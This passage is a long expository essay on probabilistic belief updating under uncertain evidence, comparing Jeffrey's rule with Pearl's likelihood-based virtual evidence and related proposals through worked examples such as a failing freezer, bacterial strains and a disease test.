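The philosopher Hartry Field pressed the input problem for Jeffrey's rule in 1978. A new credence of 0.80 depends on both the experience and what the agent believed beforehand, so two agents who hear the same muffled noise may need different inputs. The rule doesn't specify what either input should be.

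Trpin gives an example of what goes wrong if everyone uses the same input. Three people watch a die land in light too dim to tell whether it shows red or blue. Beforehand, the first was 99.9% sure that every face was red, the second that every face was blue, and the third that three faces were red and three blue. If the dim view sets everyone's credence in a red result at 0.5, the third person's beliefs don't change, but the first two lose their confidence and end up giving equal credence to an all-red and an all-blue die, even though they couldn't distinguish red from blue.

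The natural response is to let the input depend on what each person already believed, so that the first two keep their opinions. Leitgeb and Pettigrew use a similar idea from Marc Lange to answer the complaint that the order of updates affects the result. On this view, the same new credences reflect different experiences when the starting beliefs differ. But the agent still has to work out how much its earlier beliefs should count.

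Jeffrey can reply that strict conditionalization has an input problem too. It applies once the agent is certain of E, but doesn't specify when the agent should become certain. He writes that the senses are not "telegraph lines" over which the world sends sentences to condition on. This is fair, but a strict conditionalizer's inputs are often easier to check. Several people can confirm that an alarm sounded, while it is much harder to confirm that 0.80 was the right probability to assign after hearing a muffled noise. When the source's error rates are known, as they are for the alarm, the agent can calculate the input instead of guessing it.

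### Minimizing inaccuracy

Leitgeb and Pettigrew ask which update method an agent should expect to bring its credences closest to the truth. They measure the inaccuracy of a set of credences by its squared distance from the set that assigns 1 to the actual possibility and 0 to all others. The agent should choose the new credences with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated with its old credences.

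If the agent has learned E for certain, it counts only the possibilities in which E is true, and the best choice is strict conditionalization. In Jeffrey's cases the agent still counts every possibility, and the only requirement is that the alternatives get their new credences. Jeffrey's rule multiplies the credence of every possibility within an alternative by the same number. Leitgeb and Pettigrew prove that the best choice instead adds the same number to each of these credences (a negative number if the alternative has become less probable). If this would take some credences below zero, they are set to zero and the number is adjusted so that the credences within the alternative still add up to its new credence.

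In their example, a distant figure is Paul, Jeff or Taj, with credences of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Paul and Jeff are men and Taj is a woman, and a glimpse sets the credence that the figure is male at 1/2. Jeffrey's rule gives 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2, while the additive rule gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The expected inaccuracies are 0.780 and about 0.778. (The paper prints 35/54 for the second figure, but its formula gives 7/9.)

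The rules differ much more in the cold store:

| Possibility | Before the experience | Jeffrey's rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezer failed, stock spoiled | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Freezer failed, stock sound | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Freezer working, stock spoiled | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Freezer working, stock sound | 0.855 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Total credence in spoiled stock | 0.115 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

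The additive rule lowers the credence in spoilage given failure from 0.70 to 0.525 and rules out spoiled stock in a working freezer. A muffled noise supports neither change. The additive answer also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. If the agent splits "freezer failed, stock spoiled" into two equally probable cases, according to whether the meat or the fish went off first, the credence in spoilage under the additive rule rises from 0.42 to about 0.54. Jeffrey's rule still gives 0.57. But the additive rule can raise a credence from zero, which Jeffrey's rule can't do.

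Leitgeb and Pettigrew use a squared measure of inaccuracy, arguing that other measures lead to dilemmas. If the penalty is instead the negative logarithm of the credence given to the actual possibility, the same minimization yields Jeffrey's rule.

The other assumption is that the experience constrains only the credences in the alternatives. If it also requires the conditional credences to stay the same, Jeffrey's rule is the only candidate left. Leitgeb and Pettigrew call the rule illegitimate at the start of their paper, but they later say that the two rules solve the same problem under different constraints and that neither is more "logically valid". They don't think rigidity should always be a constraint, and the smell of rotting meat shows why. But the agent has a good reason to impose rigidity for the muffled noise, because the noise is not evidence about how failed freezers affect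 meat.

### Reaching a false conclusion from accurate observations

Trpin describes a microbiologist, Freya, whose sample contains one of two strains of bacteria. A certain characteristic is present in 75% of the parts of a strain A sample and in every part of a strain B sample. Freya starts with a credence of 0.5 in each strain, and her sample is in fact strain B. She inspects 40 parts, all of which have the characteristic, and after each inspection she is 70% sure that the part has it.

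Before the first inspection, she expects to find the characteristic with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875. The inspection lowers that probability to 0.70. Only strain A allows the characteristic to be absent, so her credence in strain A rises to 0.60. It reaches 0.89 after ten inspections and about 0.99 after forty. Even if she had begun 99% sure of strain B, which is the true one, her credence in strain A would reach 0.47 after only two inspections. To favour strain B in the long run, she would have to be more than 87.5% sure after each inspection that the characteristic is there.

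Freya's confidence doesn't have to be constant. In another version there are five strains, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of parts have the characteristic, and the sample is the 100% strain. Freya is alternately 90% and 60% sure that the characteristic is present. After 250 inspections she is 99% sure that the sample is the 75% strain, because her average confidence was 75%.

Trpin calls these observations non-misleading because Freya always thinks the characteristic is more likely present than absent, and she is always right. One could object that they are misleading, since the first inspection lowers her credence in something true from 0.875 to 0.70. Trpin answers with a case in which the observations raise credence in the truth. A die has either six blue faces or four blue and two red. It is in fact all blue, but an observer starts with a credence of only 0.01 that it is. She watches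 it land blue again and again, each time 70% sure of what she saw. Her credence that the die is all blue rises, but it levels off at 0.10 however long she watches.

In both stories the input looks wrong. If Freya were well calibrated, the characteristic would be absent about 30% of the time when she was 70% sure of it, but in her sample it is never absent. If the 70% is instead meant to express how strongly what she saw favoured presence over absence, it should have made her more confident than 0.875. So Trpin's result is mainly a warning about repeatedly feeding the rule the same figure. This matters in practice because it is easy to imagine a detector that reports "70%" every time, and nothing in the rule would alert the agent to the problem.

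Strict conditionalization avoids Freya's problem, but Trpin notes that this assumes agents become certain only of truths. An agent that takes every freezer alarm as fact does not meet that condition.

Trpin considers letting agents decline to update when an experience seems too insignificant to overturn a strong opinion. This would save Freya, but it could also protect a false opinion. Someone who was 99% sure that the die had two red faces could dismiss every observation against this. The rule would also become hard to fault, because its defenders could blame any bad result on an update the agent should have declined. Another option is to give extra credence to the hypothesis that best explains the uncertain evidence. Trpin says that this does better than Jeffrey's rule in some cases, but an agent that adopts it is open to a Dutch book again.

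## Updating by likelihood ratio, and how it differs from Jeffrey's rule

Freya's problem goes away if her 70% describes how strongly each inspection favours the characteristic, instead of the credence she should end up with. Before the first inspection, her odds that the part has the characteristic are 7 to 1, a credence of 0.875. Evidence that favours its presence by 7 to 3 raises that credence to about 0.94. After forty such inspections she is 99.8% sure of strain B, the true one, whereas Jeffrey's rule left her 99% sure of strain A.

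The computer scientist Judea Pearl described this method for uncertain evidence in 1988 and called it virtual evidence. Like Jeffrey's rule, it changes the agent's credences without making any claim about the freezer or the bacteria certain. But its input is a likelihood ratio, which the agent combines with what it already believed.

### Adding an imagined event

Pearl designed the method for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with an arrow from each variable to those that directly depend on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of the variables that point to it. In the cold store, an arrow runs from the freezer to the stock, and the stock's table contains the spoilage rates of 0.70 and 0.05.

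Suppose the agent hears a muffled noise and judges that such a noise is four times as probable if the freezer has failed as if it is working. It adds an imagined event V to the network, with an arrow from the freezer to V, and gives V a probability of, for example, 0.80 if the freezer has failed and 0.20 if it is working. It then conditions on V as though it had observed V for certain. The credence in failure becomes 0.08 / 0.26 = 4/13 and the credence in spoilage becomes 0.25, as they did after the alarm.

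As with the alarm, only the ratio of these two probabilities matters. This makes the method useful when the agent has a recording of the noise but no idea how probable that exact recording was, because it only has to judge how many times more probable the recording is under one alternative than under the other. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* defends the method partly because the agent doesn't have to calculate its prior credences conditional on the virtual evidence. It also argues that an agent that updates this way can never expect to be worse off for using free uncertain evidence, as long as the pieces of virtual evidence it considers possible are mutually exclusive and cover every case.

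The method works with more than two alternatives. *An explication of uncertain evidence in Bayesian networks* (Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program that reads a smudged letter. The image has a probability of 0.8 if the writer meant "v", 0.4 if she meant "u", 0.1 if she meant "n", and zero for every other letter. These numbers don't need to sum to 1, because they are not credences in the letters. The program has no information about the language of the text, so the agent must supply the letter frequencies. If "u" is three times as common as "v" in that language, and "n" seven times as common, the final credences are 0.30 for "v", 0.44 for "u" and 0.26 for "n". The most probable letter is therefore "u", although "v" fits the image best.

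The only arrow into V comes from the freezer, so V is relevant to the stock only through the freezer. This is the rigidity condition again, and a smell of rotting meat violates it here too. The repair is easier than it was for Jeffrey's rule, which would have required the agent to supply final credences for all four combinations of freezer and stock states. Here the agent adds a second arrow into V, from the stock, and states how probable the smell is in each combination. If the smell is ten times as probable with spoiled stock as with sound stock, whatever the state of the freezer, the credence in failure rises from 0.10 to 0.36, and the credence in spoilage given failure rises from 0.70 to 0.96.

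Valtorta, Kim and Vomlel (2001), in *Soft Evidential Update for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems*, use the same diagram to check whether Jeffrey's rule applies. Diaconis and Zabell had called rigidity a psychological condition that mathematics cannot help anyone check, but Valtorta and his co-authors reply that an agent can add the evidence to its network and see whether the other variable is independent of it once the alternatives are known. The value of Jeffrey's cloth passes this test because the look of the cloth by candlelight bears on its value only through its colour, but the type of candle fails because it and the colour both affect how the cloth looks.

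### Two readings of "80% sure"

A technician listens to the freezer over the phone and says, "I'm 80% sure it has failed." She might mean that, taking everything into account, including how rarely freezers fail, she puts the probability of failure at 0.80. If the agent has nothing to add to her judgement, it should adopt the same figure, and Jeffrey's rule then gives 0.57 for spoilage. Or she might mean that what she heard is four times as likely if the freezer has failed as if it hasn't. In that case the agent should put the probability of failure at 0.31 and of spoilage at 0.25.

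Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, trace the difference between the rules to how people specify the evidence. Jeffrey's rule takes as input the effect of the evidence on belief once the agent has accepted it, which depends on both the evidence and the earlier beliefs, whereas Pearl's method takes only the strength of the evidence. Other writers describe these inputs as "all things considered" and "nothing else considered", respectively.

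The table applies both readings to several stated figures, starting each time from a credence of 0.10 in failure.

| "I'm this sure it has failed" | As a final credence: failure | Spoilage | As a likelihood ratio: failure | Spoilage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.10 | 0.115 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

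*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) draws a contrast that the rows for 10% and 50% illustrate. An agent learns nothing under Jeffrey's rule when the input matches what it already believed, and nothing under Pearl's method when the evidence is equally probable under every alternative. So if someone says "fifty-fifty" to mean "I couldn't tell", and the agent reads the figure as a final credence, its credence in failure will quintuple.

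The two readings also give different answers when the uncertainty is about a test result. In Jacobs's example, 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease and Pearl's method gives 3%. Before anyone looked, the probability of a positive result was only about 6%. Jeffrey's rule raises it to 80%, while Pearl's method treats the 80% as a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, which raises it to about 20%. If the reader were certain of the result, both methods would give the same probability of disease.

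Software has made the ambiguity worse. Ben Mrad and colleagues surveyed Bayesian network programs in April 2014 and found that at least four used "soft evidence" for likelihood ratios: BNT, Bayes Server, AgenaRisk and, in its user's manual, BayesiaLab. But Valtorta and his co-authors use "soft evidence" for a final distribution that replaces the old one, and so did the program ProBT. Other programs called the likelihood version "virtual evidence" or "likelihood evidence", and Netica offered Jeffrey's rule under the name "calibration". A user who typed 0.8 and 0.2 into a box marked "soft evidence" could get 0.31 from one program and 0.80 from another. Ben Mrad and colleagues propose replacing the term with "likelihood evidence" and "probabilistic evidence". These programs may have changed their labels since then, but the older manuals and papers are still in circulation.

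### Converting one input into the other

An agent can turn any input for Jeffrey's rule into a likelihood ratio that has the same effect. Ben Mrad and colleagues, citing Chan and Darwiche, divide each alternative's new credence by its old one and use the results as the likelihoods. When the credence in failure moves from 0.10 to 0.80, failure gets 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 and a working freezer gets 0.20 / 0.90 = 2/9. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8 / (2/9) = 36, which moves the odds of failure from 1:9 to 4:1.

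A ratio of 36 is much stronger evidence than the alarm, whose ratio is 4. But the same input of 0.80 would be weaker evidence for an agent that started with a higher probability. It is equivalent to a ratio of 4 if the agent starts at 0.50, and to a ratio of 1, which is no evidence, if the agent starts at 0.80. If the agent starts at 0.90, the ratio is 4/9, which is evidence against failure.

Jeffrey's cloth example can also be expressed in likelihoods. The observer's credences in green, blue and violet went from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so the likelihoods are in the proportions 56 : 20 : 3. Suppose someone else got the same look at the cloth, but had been told that it was probably violet and started from 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Applying the same likelihoods, she would end at 0.56, 0.20 and 0.24. This is more sensible than making her adopt the first observer's final credences.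 Updating by likelihoods also works better in Trpin's example, where three people watch a die land in dim light. A look that favours neither red nor blue has a likelihood ratio of 1, so all three keep their opinions.

### Counting the prior twice, or not at all

If an agent mistakes a final credence for a likelihood ratio, it counts the prior twice. Suppose the alarm's manufacturer builds Bayes' theorem into the device, so that when the alarm sounds, the display shows "probability of failure: 31%". This figure already accounts for freezers failing on only 10% of nights. An agent that treats the corresponding odds, about 4 to 9, as a likelihood ratio and multiplies them by its prior odds of 1 to 9 gets odds of 4 to 81. Its credence in failure then drops from 0.10 to about 0.05, even though the alarm is evidence of failure.

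The reverse mistake is the prosecutor's fallacy, which ignores the prior and turns a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 into a credence of 0.80. It can also discard earlier evidence. Ben Mrad and colleagues describe Mr Flipo, who works in a factory where half the workers suffer from shortness of breath and one in ten smokes. If the agent knows nothing else about him, it can use these frequencies as its credences about him. But if it already knows that he has recently been to Asia, which matters to the diagnosis, it cannot, because the frequencies don't take his trip into account.

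In the cold store, the agent might likewise hear the alarm and then find a service record showing that this model is out of order on only 5% of nights. The agent should replace its original 10% with 5% and apply the alarm's likelihood ratio of 4 again, which gives a credence in failure of 0.17. Setting that credence to 0.05 would discard the evidence from the alarm.

We can find out whether a source's figure is a final credence or a likelihood ratio by asking if it would change were failures rarer. A final credence would fall, but a likelihood ratio would stay the same as long as the freezers that did fail made the same sort of noise.

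### Order and repetition

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.10 in failure and receives two inputs for Jeffrey's rule about the same alternatives, first 0.80 and then 0.30. It ends with a credence of 0.30 in failure. If the inputs arrive in the reverse order, it ends at 0.80, because each input overwrites the one before. If the agent instead reads the same figures as likelihood ratios of 4 to 1 and 3 to 7, it multiplies its odds by both and ends at 0.16 in either order.

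The two rules also give different results when evidence is repeated. A second report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the credence in failure from 0.31 to 0.64, provided the two reports are independent given the freezer's state. Two alarms wired to the same faulty probe would not meet this condition. Under Jeffrey's rule, a second input of 0.80 changes nothing, because the agent's credence is already 0.80.

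Inputs about different questions can also interfere with each other. If one experience sets the credence in failure at 0.80 and the next sets the credence in spoilage at 0.20, the second update lowers the credence in failure to 0.64. If the order is reversed, the agent ends with 0.80 for failure and 0.67 for spoilage. Ben Mrad and colleagues list algorithms for cases where both figures must hold at the end. The basic method repeats the updates until the credences settle on values that satisfy both, and the order of the figures then has no effect.

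Whether the dependence on order is a fault depends on what the inputs mean. Liu, Sekatski and Scarani (2026), in *Quantum Belief Characterization*, explain the dependence by saying that uncertain evidence of this kind is not objective data and has meaning only relative to the agent's current beliefs. Lange's answer to the complaint about order relies on the same idea, which can be put in numbers by converting the inputs to likelihood ratios. An input of 0.30 is evidence for failure if the agent starts at 0.10 (a ratio of about 3.9) but evidence against failure if it arrives after 0.80 (a ratio of about 0.11), so swapping the inputs changes the evidence.

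Field answered the input problem by rewriting Jeffrey's rule so that its input would measure the experience alone. In his version, the agent multiplies its old odds by e^(2α), where α is positive if the experience supports the proposition and negative if it counts against it. The muffled noise, with a ratio of 4, has an α of about 0.69. Two experiences with values α and β multiply the odds by e^(2α + 2β) in either order.

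*Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (Wagner 2002) builds on a variant of this proposal but drops Field's assumption that the input measures a physical stimulus. It uses Bayes factors, the new odds between two alternatives divided by the old odds. If identical learning means identical Bayes factors rather than identical final credences, the order of updates by Jeffrey's rule does not affect the result. Wagner concludes that the worry about order was unjustified.

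It matters which measure of change the agent uses. *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"* (Wagner, 2021) reports that Jeffrey once tried to make updates commute by using a different measure, the new probability divided by the old. He later found the remedy but never discussed the mistake in print. An agent can't always apply the same ratio to a different starting probability. Moving failure from 0.10 to 0.80 multiplies its probability by 8, but an agent that starts at 0.31 can't multiply its credence by 8, because the result would be greater than 1. Odds have no upper limit, so they don't have this problem.

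Bayes factors don't tell the agent how much evidence a repeated experience adds to the earlier ones, so the agent still has to judge that itself. If it plays the same recording of the muffled noise ten times and applies a ratio of 4 each time, it will become almost certain of failure, even though it learned nothing after the first playing.

### One patient or many

The difference between the rules can look like a disagreement about a simple calculation. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs and Stein, 2023) gives an example in which a disease affects 5% of people, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Three tests give two positive results and one negative. Short programs that all look reasonable compute the probability of disease as 64%, 33% and 9%.

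The 64% comes from treating the results as three independent tests of one person. Each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 18, and the negative result multiplies them by about 0.11. The 33% comes from Jeffrey's rule, which averages the probability of disease after a single positive test (about 49%) and after a single negative test (about 0.6%), with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. That average would be right for a person drawn at random from a group in which two-thirds had tested positive, if we knew nothing else about the group. The program that returns 9% makes a single Pearl update with the proportions 2/3 and 1/3 as likelihoods, as if there had been one test with a result that was hard to read.

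With 2,000 positive results and 1,000 negative ones, the first calculation gives nearly 100%, while the other two do not change. Jacobs and Stein therefore describe the choice as between learning about an individual and learning about a population. For a patient who has taken three tests, 64% is the only right answer, assuming the errors are independent.

*Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (Jacobs, 2024) gives a similar problem in which the test is positive for 40% of healthy people. Here the rules disagree about the direction of the change. For one person with two positive results and one negative, the probability of disease falls from 5% to about 4%, because a negative result is stronger evidence than two positives combined. Jeffrey's averaging raises it to about 7%. Jacobs sent the problem to about a hundred academic colleagues in artificial intelligence and medical statistics, and seventeen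 replied. Several used Pearl's update to find the probability of disease and nobody used Jeffrey's, but there was little agreement overall. He didn't intend this as a systematic study, and it doesn't show how common the confusion is.

### Choosing a rule

Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct beliefs and Pearl's method to improve them. An agent corrects its beliefs when it faces a new state of affairs that conflicts with what it predicted, and improves them when it adds further evidence to what it knows. He admits that this guidance is vague. The degree of surprise doesn't determine which rule to use. An alarm on a quiet night may be very surprising, but if its error rates are known, the agent should still combine it with the prior.

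Valtorta and his co-authors give a more practical criterion for software agents that send each other messages. If the receiver might know something relevant that the sender doesn't, the sender should report what it observed and how reliable its observations are, and the receiver should treat this as virtual evidence. If the sender is the recognized authority on a question, and nothing the receiver knows could improve the sender's answer, the receiver should replace its own credence with the sender's. In the cold store, an engineer who has taken the compressor apart might be such an authority, but someone who has only heard the alarm would not be.

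In *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, Munk, Mead and Wood (2023) choose the update method by the form of the statement about the evidence. They recommend Jeffrey's rule if the statement gives a probability distribution for the quantity itself, and virtual evidence if it gives the probability of the observation for each value of the quantity. Other statements describe how a quantity is distributed given the hidden cause the agent wants to infer, for example when repeated exact measurements vary because the apparatus is shaky. For these they use a newer method, distributional evidence, which treats the whole distribution as the observation. They present these recommendations as proposals, not fundamental truths.

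A reading such as "0.5 s ± 0.05 s" fits more than one of these forms. It might mean that the true time is normally distributed around 0.5 seconds, or that readings are normally distributed around the true time. In one experiment, a student drops a ball from a height of one metre, times the fall at 0.43 seconds and wants to infer the strength of gravity. The experiment defines the timing error of 0.025 seconds as the scatter of readings around the true time, so virtual evidence is the correct form. It gives a distribution that comfortably covers the true value of about 9.81 metres per second squared. Jeffrey's rule gives a different distribution that also covers this value, while distributional evidence gives a narrow one that almost rules it out.

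Another experiment uses bell-shaped distributions, with Jeffrey's rule as the correct choice. In one setting, the agent expects the hidden quantity to be near −10, with a standard deviation of 2, but the evidence indicates that a related quantity is near 2. If both methods use an error of 2, the formulas give the hidden quantity an average of −0.4 under Jeffrey's rule and −4.7 under virtual evidence. The averages differ because Jeffrey's rule discards the agent's earlier opinion about the related quantity, while virtual evidence keeps it. In a setting with a vaguer prior and a smaller error, the two answers are almost identical. In the third experiment, which uses simulated data about a planet orbiting the star Kepler-90, the two methods agree on three orbital quantities, but Jeffrey's rule gives a clearly different orbital period.

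Munk and colleagues decided in advance which interpretation was correct in each experiment, so their results can't show which one scientists usually intend. The results do show that choosing the wrong interpretation can matter a great deal or hardly at all. The risk is greatest when the evidence is vague and conflicts with a confident prior.

Munk and colleagues also prove a condition for Jeffrey's rule to be consistent with the model the agent started from. Its inputs must be credences that the agent could have reached by applying Bayes' theorem to some report. In the cold store, the agent's credences in failure, averaged over all the reports it might receive, must equal its prior of 0.10. Reports that raise its credence to 0.80 can therefore come on at most one night in eight, because if they came more often, the average would exceed 0.10 even if every other report lowered the credence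 to zero. A detector that gives "80%" every night fails the condition. So does Freya's constant 70%, because she expected to find the characteristic 87.5% of the time. In realistic models the condition is usually too hard to check in full. When an input fails, Munk and colleagues suggest revising the model or getting better data.

### Conditioning in a larger space

Pearl's imagined event strengthens the strict conditionalizer's reply to Jeffrey that the agent must have learned something else for certain. In 1982, Diaconis and Zabell worked out when an agent could have reached its new credences by conditioning on an event in a larger space of possibilities. With a finite or countable number of possibilities, it could have done so if and only if there is a fixed number B such that no possibility's new credence is more than B times its old one. With finitely many possibilities, this condition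 fails only if the agent has raised a credence from zero.

For the move from 0.10 to 0.80, the smallest such number is 8. To build the event, the agent divides each possibility's new credence by 8 times its old one, and uses the result as the probability of the event in that possibility. The event then has probability 1 if the freezer has failed and 1/36 if it is working. Its overall probability is 0.10 + 0.90 / 36 = 1/8, the limit we derived earlier from consistency. Conditioning on it gives 0.80 for failure and 0.57 for spoilage, the same values as Jeffrey's rule gives.

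Gyenis (2014) concludes in *Bayes rules all* that Jeffrey's kind of learning is just a special case of conditioning if we accept either that learning can change which propositions an agent considers, as well as their probabilities, or that an agent can update on propositions it otherwise has no credences for. Munk and colleagues lean the same way, since they find it more intuitive to suppose that some evidence, perhaps unknown, must have produced the new credences.

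Jeffrey could accept the mathematics and still reject the conclusion. The construction starts from the final credence of 0.80 and works backwards to an event that would justify it. If the agent had moved to 0.60 by mistake, the same method would have produced an event for that credence. So the existence of a suitable event doesn't show that the agent learned it, or that the new credence was reasonable. The construction also doesn't give the listener who recognized Gielgud's voice a proposition she could have considered beforehand.

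The larger space also brings back some certainty, which Jeffrey wanted to avoid even in this limited form. After the update, the event has probability 1 and keeps it under strict conditionalization, although the agent can still revise its credence in failure.

The theorem therefore can't settle whether people always learn by becoming certain of something. It is more useful to someone building a software agent, who can often choose what the agent records. If the event is a real entry in a log, such as "the microphone registered a noise of this type", the builder can test its probabilities. Noises of that type should occur on about one night in eight overall, and on one in 36 of the nights when the freezer is working. If they occur much more often than that when the freezer is working, the move to 0.80 was too large.

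## Doubts about the source of a report

An agent sometimes updates on a report and then learns that its source was faulty. Suppose the cold store agent hears the alarm and moves its credence in failure from 0.10 to 0.80 by Jeffrey's rule. An hour later it learns that the alarm has been stuck on since the day before, so it would have sounded whether or not the freezer had failed. This removes the agent's only reason for raising its credence, so the credence should return to 0.10, even though a stuck alarm is no evidence that the freezer is working.

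Philosophers call it undermining when new information removes the support a report gave without itself counting against the report's content. John Pollock made a similar distinction in his theory of defeasible reasoning, which covers conclusions that later information can overturn. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) explains that an undercutting defeater attacks the connection between a reason and its conclusion, while a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying the conclusion. Learning that the alarm is stuck is an undercutting defeater for its warning, whereas the technician's "it's fine" is a rebutting one.

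### Why the credence stays at 0.80

Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that Jeffrey's rule can't make this correction. His argument uses rigidity and the further premise that, before the alarm sounded, the state of the alarm was independent of the state of the freezer. Suppose the agent gave a credence of 0.10 to S, the proposition that the alarm is stuck.

1. Before the alarm, S is equally probable either way: P_old(S | F) = P_old(S | not F) = 0.10.
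2. The alarm sets P_new(F) at 0.80, and rigidity keeps both conditional credences at 0.10.
3. So P_new(S) = 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.10.
4. And P_new(F and S) = 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08.
5. Therefore P_new(F | S) = 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80.

When the agent conditions on S, that the alarm is stuck, its credence in failure stays at 0.80. It also stays there if the agent learns S with less than certainty, because the credence in failure is 0.80 whether or not the alarm is stuck, and any average of 0.80 and 0.80 is 0.80. The same happens with other numbers. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, notes that a rigid update can create new dependence between some propositions, but never between its own input and something that was independent of that input.

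The other rules have the same problem. An agent that conditioned on "the freezer has failed" keeps its probability of failure at 1, and one that used virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and drew an arrow to the imagined event from the freezer alone, keeps it at 0.31.

### Commutativity or holism

A natural reply is that the agent chose the wrong input. According to confirmational holism, what an experience supports depends on the agent's background beliefs. An agent that already knows the alarm is stuck should feed 0.10 into Jeffrey's rule when it hears the alarm, and only an agent that trusts the alarm should feed in 0.80. But then the input depends on whether the agent learns that the alarm is stuck before or after hearing it.

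| Order of events | Credence in failure after the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds, then the agent learns it is stuck | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The agent learns it is stuck, then the alarm sounds | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The agent has the same two experiences in both rows but ends up with different beliefs. An update method commutes if the order of experiences doesn't affect the final beliefs, so this one doesn't commute. The agent could make the rows agree by moving to 0.80 even when it hears an alarm it knows is stuck, but that would give up holism. Weisberg concluded that strict conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule can't satisfy both commutativity and holism, and he thought the conflict with holism was the deeper fault.

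Lange answers complaints about order by arguing that swapping the inputs also changes the experiences behind them. That doesn't help with the table, where the same experiences occur in a different order. Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, objects to the defence on more general grounds. If Lange is right, she argues, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule differ from those of strict conditionalization in a way that makes them defective. The rule is then at fault either because its inputs don't commute or because it commutes inputs of the wrong kind.

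Wagner's first answer, to measure learning by Bayes factors, makes the two rows of the table agree, but on the wrong value. If the agent learns that the alarm is stuck and then applies the alarm's factor of 36, it still ends at 0.80. It should use a factor of 1 for a stuck alarm, but it can't work that out from Bayes factors alone.

Wagner's second answer, in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* (2011), is that Weisberg applied the rule to alternatives for which rigidity clearly fails. With suitable alternatives, he argues, Jeffrey's rule allows later discoveries to undermine earlier support as Weisberg demands. In the cold store, the agent could use the four combinations of alarm state and freezer state. If its new credences for the four make failure less probable given a stuck alarm, learning that the alarm is stuck will lower its credence in failure. Huber also thinks the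 paradox is not genuine. He extends this verdict to ranking theory and Dempster-Shafer theory, two rivals of Bayesianism that Weisberg had criticized on the same grounds.

This means the rule did not give a wrong answer, because it should never have been applied to "failed" and "working" alone. But the agent still has the problem it had when it smelled rotting meat, because the experience has to supply all four credences, including the connection between the alarm and the freezer.

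### Evidence that depends on a background theory

Gallow tries to calculate that connection. In his example, Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. She is 90% sure that the lighting is normal and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a trick light, which can make things look any colour. Before she saw the cube, she thought it was equally likely to be red or green, and that the trick light was no more likely to make it look red than green. Then she looks up and sees the trick light.

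We might say that she learned "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red" from seeing the cube. Conditioning on this rules out only normal lighting with a green cube, which had a credence of 0.45. The remaining credences scale up, so her credence in the trick light rises from 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18. But a red appearance gave her no reason to suspect the lighting. If the cube had looked green, the corresponding update would have raised her suspicion by the same amount. A bookmaker can exploit this by selling her a ticket for $99 that pays $110 if the lighting is normal. Once she has seen the cube, he buys the ticket back for $90, making $9 whatever colour she saw.

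On Gallow's account, the experience provides different evidence under different background theories. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if it is a trick, she has no evidence about the colour at all. She should condition on the appropriate evidence within each theory and leave her credences in the theories alone:

P_new(H) = sum over i of P_old(Tᵢ) × P_old(H | Tᵢ and Eᵢ)

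Here each Tᵢ is a background theory, and Eᵢ is the evidence she has if that theory is true. Her credence that the cube is red becomes 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95. When she learns that the light is a trick, her credence goes back to 0.50. Strict conditionalization is the special case in which the evidence is the same under every theory.

The simple version of the rule fails in the cold store. If an alarm is always right unless it is stuck, and there is a 10% chance that it is stuck, the rule gives a credence in failure of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.91. This is far too high, because a working alarm of this kind sounds on one night in ten and a stuck one sounds every night, so hearing it should make the agent more confident that the alarm is stuck.

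Gallow saw this limitation and extended the rule so that theories gain or lose credence according to how well they predicted their shared evidence. Here the shared evidence is that the alarm sounded, which had a probability of 0.10 under "in good order" and 1 under "stuck". The credence that the alarm is stuck therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.19, or about 0.53. The credence in failure becomes 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.10, which is also about 0.53.

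If the agent applies the rule one experience at a time, the order of the experiences can still affect the result. To avoid this, Gallow has the agent keep its original credences and all the evidence, with each piece tied to its background theory, and recompute from the beginning, much as Williamson does with knowledge.

### Yablo's updates without rigidity

Yablo gives up rigidity for a different reason. Suppose Al and Betty each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. Strict conditionalization gives a probability of 1/3 that both did. This is right if you learn it from a sign that somebody holds up, reading "at least one landed heads". But suppose you see one coin land heads, without being able to tell whose it is, while a curtain hides the other. The hidden coin has an even chance of heads, so the probability of two heads is 1/2. In both cases you learn that at least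 one coin landed heads, but in the second you also learn something about how that came to be true.

Yablo calls his rule active conditioning. The agent asks which fact the experience might have presented to it, and averages over the answers:

P_new(H) = sum over m of P_new(the experience presented m) × P_old(H | the experience presented m)

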